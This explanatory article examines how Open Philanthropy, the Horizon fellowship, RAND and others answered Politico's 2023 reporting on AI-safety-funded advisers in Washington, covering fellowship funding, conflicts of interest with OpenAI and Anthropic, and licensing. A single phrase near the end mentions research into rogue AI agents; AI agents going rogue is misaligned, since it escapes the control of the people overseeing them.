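# Replies from Open Philanthropy, Horizon and the AI safety community to Brendan Bordelon's Politico reporting

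## What did Bordelon report, and whom did he name?

On 13 October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Its reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote that an organisation with Silicon Valley money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen advisers on artificial intelligence in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. He said these advisers had close ties to a wider network that was drawing Washington's attention towards the risk that AI could cause human extinction, and perhaps away from the harm that AI already does. The money came from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and reached the advisers through a small nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

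Open Philanthropy and Horizon both replied in the article, and most institutional replies since then have also been statements to reporters. A modest number of readers continued the argument on the EA Forum and LessWrong, public discussion sites for effective altruists and people who work on AI safety.

Bordelon covers tech lobbying. According to his Politico staff page, *Brendan Bordelon*, he joined in 2022 after reporting for National Journal, and he follows the industry's influence on policy for AI, advanced microchips and quantum computing. That beat largely explains why his article focuses on money and access and makes little attempt to settle whether advanced AI could kill everyone.

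### The funder, the movement and the fellowship

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, makes many of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* says Open Philanthropy launched in 2011 and has given $7 billion so far. AI is one of its many programmes, which also include global health, farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness.

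Its founders and many of its early staff sympathised with effective altruism (EA), according to Semafor. EA is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Bordelon sketched its history in a later article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. The movement emerged at Oxford University and at first favoured measurable charity, such as mosquito nets against malaria. Many of its members later prioritised existential risks (risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster), especially the risk from AI. EA's public standing was poor in October 2023. Bordelon introduced it to Politico's readers as the movement made famous by Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

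Horizon's co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, has a doctorate in political science and worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. He then helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University whose main funder was Open Philanthropy. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he traced the idea for the fellowship to his time recruiting there. He kept meeting people who knew the technology well but had no policy experience. Hiring them was risky, and there were few programmes where he could send them for training.

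The fellowship he built has three stages:

1. Training lasts roughly ten weeks, part-time and mostly online. Fellows learn who the players in Washington are and how to write for policymakers, and they hear from people who have worked there for years.
2. In the matching stage, fellows talk to possible host organisations: congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon helps with introductions and interview preparation, but the host has to want the fellow and the fellow has to want the host. Nearly all fellows find a place, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026).
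3. The fellow then works full-time at the host organisation for one or two years, and Horizon pays the salary. Someone can spend the first year at a think tank and the second in Congress.

The Chronicle reported that in late 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and a health-insurance stipend, while junior fellows earned $70,000. Pay has since risen to between $78,000 and $190,000 or more, according to a job notice at Rutgers. Zwetsloot wanted pay high enough not to put people off, but not so high that it would attract those who would never stay on at a government salary. Fellows appeal to understaffed congressional offices because they are specialists whose salaries somebody else pays. Bordelon named the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that allows this arrangement.

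### The six charges

According to the subheading of Bordelon's article, the network was "potentially boxing out other worries and benefiting top AI companies". The full text adds several other complaints without separating them, some in Bordelon's own voice and some in the words of four critics.

Two of the critics are computer scientists. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how AI systems harm marginalised groups. The month before, she had attended the Senate's AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of senators, researchers and technology executives. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor at Brown University, co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The other two have backgrounds in government ethics. Tim Stretton directs the congressional oversight initiative at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. David Skaggs, a former Democratic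 congressman from Colorado, long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics.

Pulled apart, their complaints and Bordelon's come to six charges.

**1. Open Philanthropy "effectively created" Horizon and pays its fellows.** Bordelon made this charge himself. His main evidence was the nearly $3 million that Open Philanthropy set aside in 2022 for what became Horizon's first cohort. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists the exact sum, $2,869,940, and names fifteen fellows with their hosts. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* gives the same figure. Ten of the fifteen went to think tanks and other nonprofits, three to federal agencies and two to Congress. Of the two in Congress, one joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and the other a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. The database entry shows that Open Philanthropy paid for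 the first cohort, but not who was paying for the fellows at work in October 2023.

**2. Fellows work on AI law in which their funder has an interest.** Stretton held that congressional fellows should not work on any issue in which the organisation that pays them has policy interests, and should not draft bills or educate lawmakers where their backers might gain. He also treated the funder as part of the industry: "We have [the] AI [industry] inserting its staffers into Congress". The first objection would apply to any funder with strong views on AI policy, but the second depends on Open Philanthropy having a financial stake, or something close to one, in the AI companies.

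On this point, Bordelon mostly reported where the fellows worked. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for AI companies, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Current and former fellows also worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

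Bordelon gave less evidence about what the fellows did there. He cited photographs of two of them at the Insight Forum, and an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' tasks. The same words appear in Open Philanthropy's call for applicants to the first cohort, which closed in September 2021. There they are part of a general description of congressional jobs that also lists preparing for hearings and building coalitions. Bordelon wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles" in writing AI bills, but he did not link any particular bill to them.

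**3. The arrangement hides where the money comes from.** Skaggs thought that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their links to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or the leading AI firms. He asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobby group, using an "ostensibly arm's-length foundation" to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Venkatasubramanian had a similar worry about the think tanks: lawmakers would take their advice without knowing of the conflicts behind it. "It's all kind of hidden," he said. Bordelon found many of the placements on Horizon's own website, so the more plausible complaint is that a senator who meets a "Horizon fellow" has no reason to connect the fellow with Moskovitz.

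**4. The funder has financial and family ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.** This is the easiest of the six charges to check because Bordelon gave names, dates and sums. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both Asana and OpenAI.

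Open Philanthropy had closer links to Anthropic, a rival developer founded by a former OpenAI executive. In 2021, Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in the company. Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive and by then its director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been a roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

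**5. The licensing that the network favours would protect those firms.** Under licensing, a company must have government permission to develop advanced AI. Raji argued that only a few companies could afford to comply, so a licensing rule would keep smaller rivals out and strengthen OpenAI and Anthropic: "It concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further." Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation ends up serving the firms it is meant to restrain. Venkatasubramanian agreed that limits on who may work on "risky" AI would favour the current leaders.

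Bordelon cited think tanks as evidence that people with Open Philanthropy money were pushing for licences. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a network of policy groups. He told them he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. That month, Open Philanthropy granted RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risk. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing to the House Science Committee. Paul Scharre also recommended it in his work at the Center for a New American Security, where Open Philanthropy had paid for his research in 2020.

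None of these three men was a Horizon fellow. The fellowship's only connection to licensing was a fellow in Blumenthal's office, and Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether that fellow had worked on the plan. The charge is much stronger against Open Philanthropy's think-tank grants than against the fellows.

**6. Attention to extinction crowds out present harms.** Raji called the network's concerns "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared that lawmakers would neglect bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Venkatasubramanian called the extinction scenarios "speculative science fiction". He said Congress has little patience for technology and may pass one law on AI and then move on. If he is right, the worries of whoever has its attention at that moment could displace the others.

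Alongside this charge, Bordelon cited sums much larger than Horizon's. CSET received $55 million from Open Philanthropy before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. RAND's two grants in the spring of 2023 came to more than $15 million, including $10 million for biosecurity. Bordelon also had some evidence that the message was influencing lawmakers. After hearing Alstott and others testify, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". Such fear would not necessarily stop a senator from voting for a privacy law, and Bordelon named no measure on present harms that Congress had dropped or delayed because of concern about extinction. He also reported that civil rights and consumer groups had held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in late September, though Raji argued that these groups had far less money and organisation.

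### Reception and later articles

Fortune praised the article within days. On 17 October, Lazzaro (2023) retold Bordelon's findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* and concluded that Silicon Valley was trying to sway officials "quietly from the inside". Lazzaro went further than Bordelon by writing that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", and did not mention Horizon or any of the replies.

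Bordelon kept on with the subject:

- 3 December 2023: Bordelon (2023), in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*, reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for six AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed in the Senate.
- 15 December 2023: he reported that RAND had played a key role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI, a story that DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised the next day.
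- 30 December 2023: in *DC vs. Silicon Valley* he described a culture clash between effective altruists and Washington's policy professionals, one of whom called the movement a "cult".
- February 2024: Bordelon, in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*, reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists.
- May 2024: *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* covered a campaign against strict safety rules, with IBM and Meta in the lead and support from Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch.

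The 3 December article matters for the second charge because Stretton made much the same complaint there about the AAAS fellows. He told Bordelon that most people would object if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. He evidently objected to outside money in congressional offices generally, including Open Philanthropy's. The two programmes also overlapped, since Horizon had given AAAS $150,000 to help start its AI cohort.

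The RAND story had the widest reach. A 2024 letter on the Senate Commerce Committee's website cited Politico's finding that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts for the order, and used it to argue that RAND was close to technology companies that stood to benefit.

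## How did Open Philanthropy and Horizon answer on the fellows' independence and funding?

The two organisations have made nearly all their statements about the fellows' independence to reporters. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, and Remco Zwetsloot of Horizon both answered Bordelon in October 2023. Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy a longer interview that November, and Horizon sent a short statement to another newspaper about two years later. Neither organisation appears to have published a rebuttal. The best checks on their answers are Horizon's tax returns, which it must make public as an American charity, and Open Philanthropy's original advertisements for fellows, which are still online.

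### Who started the fellowship

Levine stressed the distance between Open Philanthropy and Horizon. He told Bordelon that Horizon's founders began "as consultants to Open Phil" and remained so until they had a legal entity and could pay the fellows themselves. He said that even in that early period, Open Philanthropy took no "active role" in choosing, training or placing fellows.

Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy a similar account. He had never run a nonprofit and had no charitable status to work under. Open Philanthropy knew him a little from CSET and liked the idea of a trial, so "they agreed to incubate it". He said he ran the project independently and always planned to move it into a separate organisation, with Open Philanthropy as one funder among several.

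"Incubate" is close to Bordelon's "effectively created", and nobody disputes the underlying facts. Horizon's tax returns also fit the order of events that Levine described. According to Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a digest of those returns, the charity made no grants in 2022, its first year, and spent only $222,005, too little to have paid fifteen fellows. Zwetsloot and his co-founder, Joan Gass, each drew $33,750 from Horizon that year. Charity Navigator lists their 2023 pay as $135,692 each, about four times as much, so they probably joined the payroll only in the last months of 2022.

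Levine's claim that Open Philanthropy took no active part is harder to reconcile with the programme's own documents. Applicants in 2021 applied to the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. On the programme page, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, Open Philanthropy wrote that "some outside advisors will help us review and evaluate applications" and promised to introduce candidates to hiring managers. Fellows who wanted a second term needed agreement from both Open Philanthropy and their host, and Open Philanthropy would pay some fellows directly through a scholarship grant.

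The consultants may have done all of this work in Open Philanthropy's name, in which case Levine was right about who read the applications. But they were Open Philanthropy's contractors, and Luke Muehlhauser, its officer for the programme, also sat on Anthropic's board by 2023. An applicant in 2021 would have had little reason to think the fellowship belonged to anyone other than Open Philanthropy.

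Horizon's first board had only three voting members, Zwetsloot, Gass and Helen Toner, who was then also a director of OpenAI. Horizon's return counted only one of the three as independent. Toner left in November 2023, and the return for that year lists two more directors.

### How the programme chose fellows

Spokespeople for both organisations told Bordelon that they did not screen candidates for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Zwetsloot added that the fellows held diverse views on it.

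Bordelon countered with a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. In it, Open Philanthropy invited candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology, but also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". This is weak evidence of screening for belief, because someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and still think it unlikely.

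The programme's earlier wording, which Bordelon did not cite, was blunter. In the summer of 2021, Open Philanthropy advertised the first cohort on the EA Forum under the title *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!*. Besides seniority, the post listed three criteria: fitness for policy work, some expertise in technology and, first on the list, "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-run future should be a leading moral priority.) Open Philanthropy added in a footnote that it welcomed people who had never worked on longtermist causes, provided they were interested in doing so later.

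The application form also asked candidates how their plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals. On the forum, someone asked how the programme differed from two older ones, TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships. An account named Technology Policy Fellowship replied that fellows would have much the same experience. One difference, it said, was that the programme was "particularly excited" to support people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term implications of a few technologies, especially AI and biosecurity.

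That is the strongest evidence against the denial. Strictly speaking, the post asked for shared priorities but did not require any particular belief. A sceptic about extinction could therefore have qualified, though I doubt many would have applied.

The criterion also applied only to the first cohort, and Zwetsloot was speaking about Horizon in the present tense. But that cohort still mattered in October 2023, because Horizon had placed fellows from it with Senator Heinrich and the Senate Commerce Committee, which both appear in Bordelon's article.

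Horizon has since dropped that wording. In its call for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reposted in July 2026, Horizon asks for expertise in a technology and willingness to learn policy, and does not mention catastrophic risk or the long term. Candidates go through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Horizon's denial is plausible for recent cohorts, but misleading if Horizon meant it to cover the 2022 fellows.

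### Who directed their work

Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular congressional offices. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. His examples of their work included auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa and biotechnology research in Russia. One fellow had helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. The equity of AI tools is the sort of present-day problem Deborah Raji feared Congress would neglect.

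Most of the congressional offices that answered Bordelon backed Horizon on supervision:

- Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decided his own policy and that his fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff.
- Young's spokesperson said the fellow there worked on biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking".
- The House Science Committee's fellow worked "under the direction of policy staff", according to its spokesperson, on priorities that included innovation and American competitiveness.
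- An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. The committee later hired the fellow full-time.

Blumenthal's spokesperson said only that the senator made his own decisions, and Rounds's office did not reply. Answers about these two offices would have helped most, because Blumenthal had a licensing plan and Rounds had a part in Schumer's AI legislation.

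None of this fully answers Stretton's objection, which was to fellows working on their funder's issues at all, whoever supervises them. A closely supervised aide can still choose which experts a senator hears from and which options the senator sees. Horizon's statement that it takes no policy positions applies only to Horizon, but Stretton was talking about Open Philanthropy, which openly holds views on AI policy.

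Under his rule, though, an AI specialist paid with Open Philanthropy's money could not work on AI, so the office would lose the expertise it took the fellow on for. The dispute is over whether Congress could get that expertise in a way that raises fewer doubts about independence. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that in an ideal world offices would have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them, and that he hoped for a day when programmes like his "are no longer necessary".

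### Who paid

Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on Horizon fellows since its first grant of nearly $3 million. He said the number was "in flux" because it depended on how many fellows and hosts extended for another year. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently, but did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its funding came from Open Philanthropy.

In November he added that Open Philanthropy's launch grants had provided "some runway" and that Horizon now had to raise money from a wide range of sources. The Chronicle of Philanthropy named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

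The tax records largely provide the missing number. The table shows Horizon's income and spending, as Siviq reports them, alongside the main gifts listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings.

| Year | Income | Spending | Main gifts on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11,937,990 | $222,005 | Good Ventures, $11,837,990; Open Philanthropy Action Fund, $100,000 |
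| 2023 | $4,351,283 | $4,214,849 | Guardian of Angels Foundation, $125,000; Maurice Amado Foundation, $10,000 |
| 2024 | $13,091,933 | $5,243,974 | National Philanthropic Trust, $7,527,232; Vanguard Charitable, $3,398,603 |

The Good Ventures gift belongs in Horizon's accounts for 2022. The two gifts in the first row add up exactly to Horizon's income for that year. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* gives the foundation's tax year as July 2022 to June 2023, which explains why Grantable dates the gift to 2023.

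Horizon's public return withholds its donors' names, but another line in it confirms the match. To show how much of its support comes from the general public, a charity like Horizon must subtract whatever any one private donor gave above 2 per cent of its total support. Two per cent of Horizon's total, $11,937,990, is $238,760, and Horizon subtracted $11,599,230. Together these come to $11,837,990, exactly what Good Ventures gave.

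All of Horizon's income in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy's side. Over Horizon's first two years, the share was at least 75 per cent of contributions. With the grant for the first cohort, the total is at least $14.8 million. Levine may have taken Bordelon's question to be about salaries alone, which did depend on extensions. The $11.8 million was not in flux, because Horizon had booked it before the end of 2022.

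The sources of Horizon's funding in later years are less clear. Horizon received $3.9 million in contributions in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, but Grantable lists the sources of only about $140,000 of that. Grantable also lists $6.5 million from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2022. That sum does not fit Horizon's accounts, because other gifts make up all of its 2022 contributions and $6.5 million is more than its total contributions in 2023.

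In 2024, roughly 86 per cent of Horizon's income came through three sponsors of donor-advised funds: National Philanthropic Trust, Vanguard Charitable and the much smaller Daffy. The share is approximate because the sponsors' accounting years may differ from Horizon's. A donor to such a fund gives money to the sponsor and later recommends where it should go, but the public record shows only the sponsor's name. Grantable lists no Good Ventures gift for that year. Horizon may well have found large new donors, as Zwetsloot said it must, but an outsider cannot tell who they are or whether any of them has ties to Open Philanthropy. David Skaggs had asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from", but the public still does not have full disclosure of Horizon's funding.

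Zwetsloot also cited a written fundraising policy. He said Horizon works independently of its donors and refuses money from anyone who appears to want "specific policy outcomes" from the fellowship. This would rule out a company that wanted a particular clause in a bill, but not a funder that wanted Washington to pay more attention to a subject. Open Philanthropy gave a purpose close to the second in 2021, when it wrote that government policy would shape AI and biotechnology and that it was therefore keen to help people interested in its priority areas gain policy experience.

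### Other fellowships and the law

Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that other groups pay for technology fellows in Congress, naming TechCongress and the AAAS. This is a sound defence of the general practice. The AAAS has placed fellows for 50 years, and in 2023 it had more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies.

The comparison is weaker on the source of the money. Bordelon reported in December 2023 that the AAAS's main programme gets most of its money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits, while five technology companies supplied about 35 per cent of the funding for its new group of six AI fellows. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the group over dinner in July. The AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where they worked, and Levine said much the same of Open Philanthropy.

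Horizon compares less favorably with TechCongress. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman first financed TechCongress, but by late 2023 it refused corporate money and relied on philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford foundations. Its founder, Travis Moore, preferred fellows with a general interest in technology and told Bordelon that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was "a red flag". The contrast is limited, though, because TechCongress has itself advertised an AI safety fellowship, with a stipend of $190,000 a year.

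The programmes are also not wholly separate. Horizon gave a grant to the AAAS and, according to Cause IQ, $240,000 to TechCongress. Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the AAAS money came from "leftover general funds". Most of what Horizon had raised by then came from Good Ventures.

None of the critics Bordelon quoted said that Horizon had broken the law. He cited the Intergovernmental Personnel Act for fellows in both Congress and federal agencies. But the Act mainly covers staff exchanges with executive agencies, and each chamber of Congress has its own ethics committee, so the Act may not be the right authority for a fellow in a senator's office. Bordelon did not say what congressional fellows must disclose, or to whom.

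### The charge returns

Horizon faced the same complaint in late 2025, in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Much of the article repeated material from 2023, including Stretton's quotation, but it added new evidence of what fellows did. In its own profiles, Horizon credited one fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee with "supporting export controls" and another at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security with research on them. These controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and many effective altruists favour them.

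The newspaper also noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign buyers of top chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on it. Many national security hawks want export controls too, so the bill is poor evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence. The profiles better support Stretton's narrower point that fellows work on issues their funder's allies care about.

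Other details supported Horizon's position. It had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays disputing apocalyptic arguments about AI.

Horizon's reply had changed little. It told the Washington Examiner that it did not "take or advance particular policy positions" and that host organisations entirely drove the fellows' work. It now added that its fellows "span the ideological spectrum, as do our many donors", but it still gave no breakdown of its funding.

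In its 2026 call for applicants, Horizon takes the same position on control, saying that fellows decide which hosts to pursue and that the host "fully" supervises and directs their work. It also reports that more than 90 per cent of its alumni have taken full-time jobs in policy and government. That outcome fits Zwetsloot's aim of bringing technical people into public service permanently. The Washington Examiner had cited the same pattern as a concern, because a fellow's influence can outlast the fellowship.

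## How did the funder and the think tanks answer the charge of conflicting interests?

Open Philanthropy did not deny any of the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic that Bordelon listed. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Mike Levine and Dustin Moskovitz explained the ties and rejected the idea that anyone was motivated by money. OpenAI declined to comment, Anthropic declined to comment on the record, and Moskovitz's company Asana did not respond.

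### The grant, the board seat and the marriage

Levine said the $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was "to support work on AI safety, not an equity investment". This is consistent with Forbes's finding in November 2025 that neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owned any of OpenAI. But Open Philanthropy was also tied to OpenAI through its head, Holden Karnofsky, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband*.

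Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI policy, who also sat on Anthropic's board, "holds no financial interest" in the company, Levine said. That means he would not profit personally, but directors have a duty of loyalty to a company whether or not they own shares. Muehlhauser therefore had obligations to an AI developer while he helped fund people who advised the government on regulating AI developers.

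Bordelon's article contains no specific reply about Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Federal ethics law treats shares owned by an official's spouse as the official's own. That rule did not bind Karnofsky, who was not an official, but it is a reasonable standard for comparison. The sums have since grown. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* cites an estimate that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 1.8 per cent of the company. At its February 2026 valuation of $380 billion, each stake is worth nearly $7 billion, though all seven have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models.

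Levine also replied more generally that it was "misguided" to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were "motivated by pecuniary interests". This is easy to believe of Moskovitz. He was worth nearly $19 billion in 2023, and he and Tuna have said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune. However, Stretton's objection to the fellowship did not depend on the backers' motives, and conflict-of-interest rules usually don't either, because nobody can observe motives directly.

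### What happened to the Anthropic shares

Moskovitz told Bordelon that any returns on his Anthropic investment "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". He said he had invested for the same reason he made grants, to address the safety and security of AI. In October 2023 he still owned the shares and had only promised to redirect the returns.

In early 2025, he and Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit. Forbes valued the stake at about $500 million and quoted Tuna as saying they moved it to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

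Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduced the opening of that day's New York Times article on Moskovitz. The article valued the stake in the billions. It also reported that Moskovitz had been a board observer at Anthropic (a board member without a vote), which Bordelon had not mentioned. Levine told the newspaper that the couple had given up the shares so they would not personally profit from selling them. He would not name the nonprofit.

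The transfer fits Moskovitz's promise and largely answers the charge that he stood to get richer, but it does not remove the conflict that Stretton described. The nonprofit that holds the shares will have more to spend if Anthropic does well, and if it pays for work on AI policy, the people doing that work have some reason to want Anthropic to succeed. Outsiders cannot check whether it does while Levine withholds its name. In giving her second reason, Tuna also in effect admitted that the arrangement, which had been in place for about four years, had looked like a conflict.

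Moskovitz's own behaviour is evidence against the charge. He told the New York Times that "A.I. is moving too fast", and said that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". He said this on the day of the flotation, when an investor trying to raise the value of his holding would be unlikely to call for a slowdown.

The financial connection now extends beyond one couple's shares. Semafor describes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for their donations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, gives the example of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated rogue AI agents at OpenAI and runs on a $36 million grant. The next wave of such funding depends on AI companies' stock market listings.

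Some people who want much stricter limits on AI now also make the charge of conflicting interests. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Funders turn down campaigns for many reasons, so the refusal alone is weak evidence of a conflict. In October 2025, though, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

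### Would licensing protect the leading companies?

Levine also denied that OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from the rules that Open Philanthropy's grantees favoured. He reasoned in three steps:

1. The rules would apply only to frontier models, the most capable and dangerous ones.
2. Only companies that "already have vast resources" build such models.
3. Start-ups and independent researchers would therefore avoid the costs and gain an advantage over the large companies.

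Raji and Venkatasubramanian were thinking of a different kind of small company, one that wants to build a frontier model and compete directly with OpenAI. It would need the same licence as OpenAI but have far less money to pay for it. Levine's start-up would never need a licence, so both arguments can be right. The effect on small companies depends on where the threshold is set and how much of the licence's cost is the same for applicants of every size.

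Suppose three companies spend $2 billion, $120 million and $10 million a year on training AI models, and any company that spends more than the threshold must pay a flat annual licence fee. The table shows that fee as a share of each company's training budget.

| Invented rule | $2 billion company | $120 million company | $10 million company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold $100 million, licence $20 million | 1% | 17% | Exempt |
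| Threshold $5 million, licence $20 million | 1% | 17% | 200% |
| Threshold $100 million, licence $1 million | 0.05% | 0.8% | Exempt |

Under the first rule, Levine is right about the smallest company and Raji is right about the middle one. Levine's argument fails if the threshold is lowered, because the smallest company would then owe twice its training budget. A cheap licence with a high threshold removes most of Raji's worry about cost.

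Besides imposing costs, a licensing system lets a government refuse a licence. Alstott, the RAND scientist with the licensing proposal, wanted requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, so limiting the number of developers seems to have been part of the aim. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said he thought many in the wider movement believe that "fewer players who are more carefully watched is safer". If so, licensing could entrench the leading companies even if its supporters cared only about safety. In that case, Levine's denial of a financial motive and Raji's prediction would both be correct.

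The companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it, but in June 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark tweeted that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's opposition makes it harder to see licensing as a scheme on Anthropic's behalf, but his reason supports Raji's view that licences would favour some companies over others.

California has since passed a law that lets us partly check Levine's first step. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it doesn't cover start-ups that train only smaller models. Only covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heavier duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A challenger with a frontier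 model but less revenue has lighter duties, which include reporting serious safety incidents to the state.

SB 53's coverage looks much like that of the rules Levine described, and its revenue test eases the problem of the middle company. But SB 53 is a transparency law and doesn't require developers to get the state's permission to train a model, so it leaves open what a licence would cost and whom a regulator would turn away.

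### RAND and the Biden order

RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that the think tank has "strict guidelines that prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes". He said the two grants from Open Philanthropy in 2023 had no bearing on RAND's recommendations.

The dates partly support him. Alstott circulated his licensing proposal in April, the same month as the first of those grants, so the money probably did not change his mind. But instead of changing minds, a funder can find people who already agree with it and pay for more of their work, and guidelines against interference do not prevent that. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, who also favoured licensing, could spend both grants at his discretion.

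Hiday confirmed Alstott's email and said Alstott had asked for secrecy "because it was not yet final". Many people circulate drafts privately, but this one had already gone to congressional staff. Alstott also told recipients that the document was "not a RAND report", so it is unclear whether RAND's guidelines on funders applied to it.

Matheny also had a tie to Anthropic. In September 2023 he joined its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company. Hiday said RAND had reviewed the position for conflicts and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". As with Muehlhauser, the reply addresses financial interests but not the possibility of divided loyalties.

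RAND's part in President Biden's executive order on AI drew a second round of questions in December 2023. Hiday defended RAND by saying that it exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's summary. But an AI researcher told Politico, in a passage quoted by the opinion site Liberty Nation, that RAND's role was an "influence operation" because RAND had recommended key provisions itself, rather than only helping the White House draft its own.

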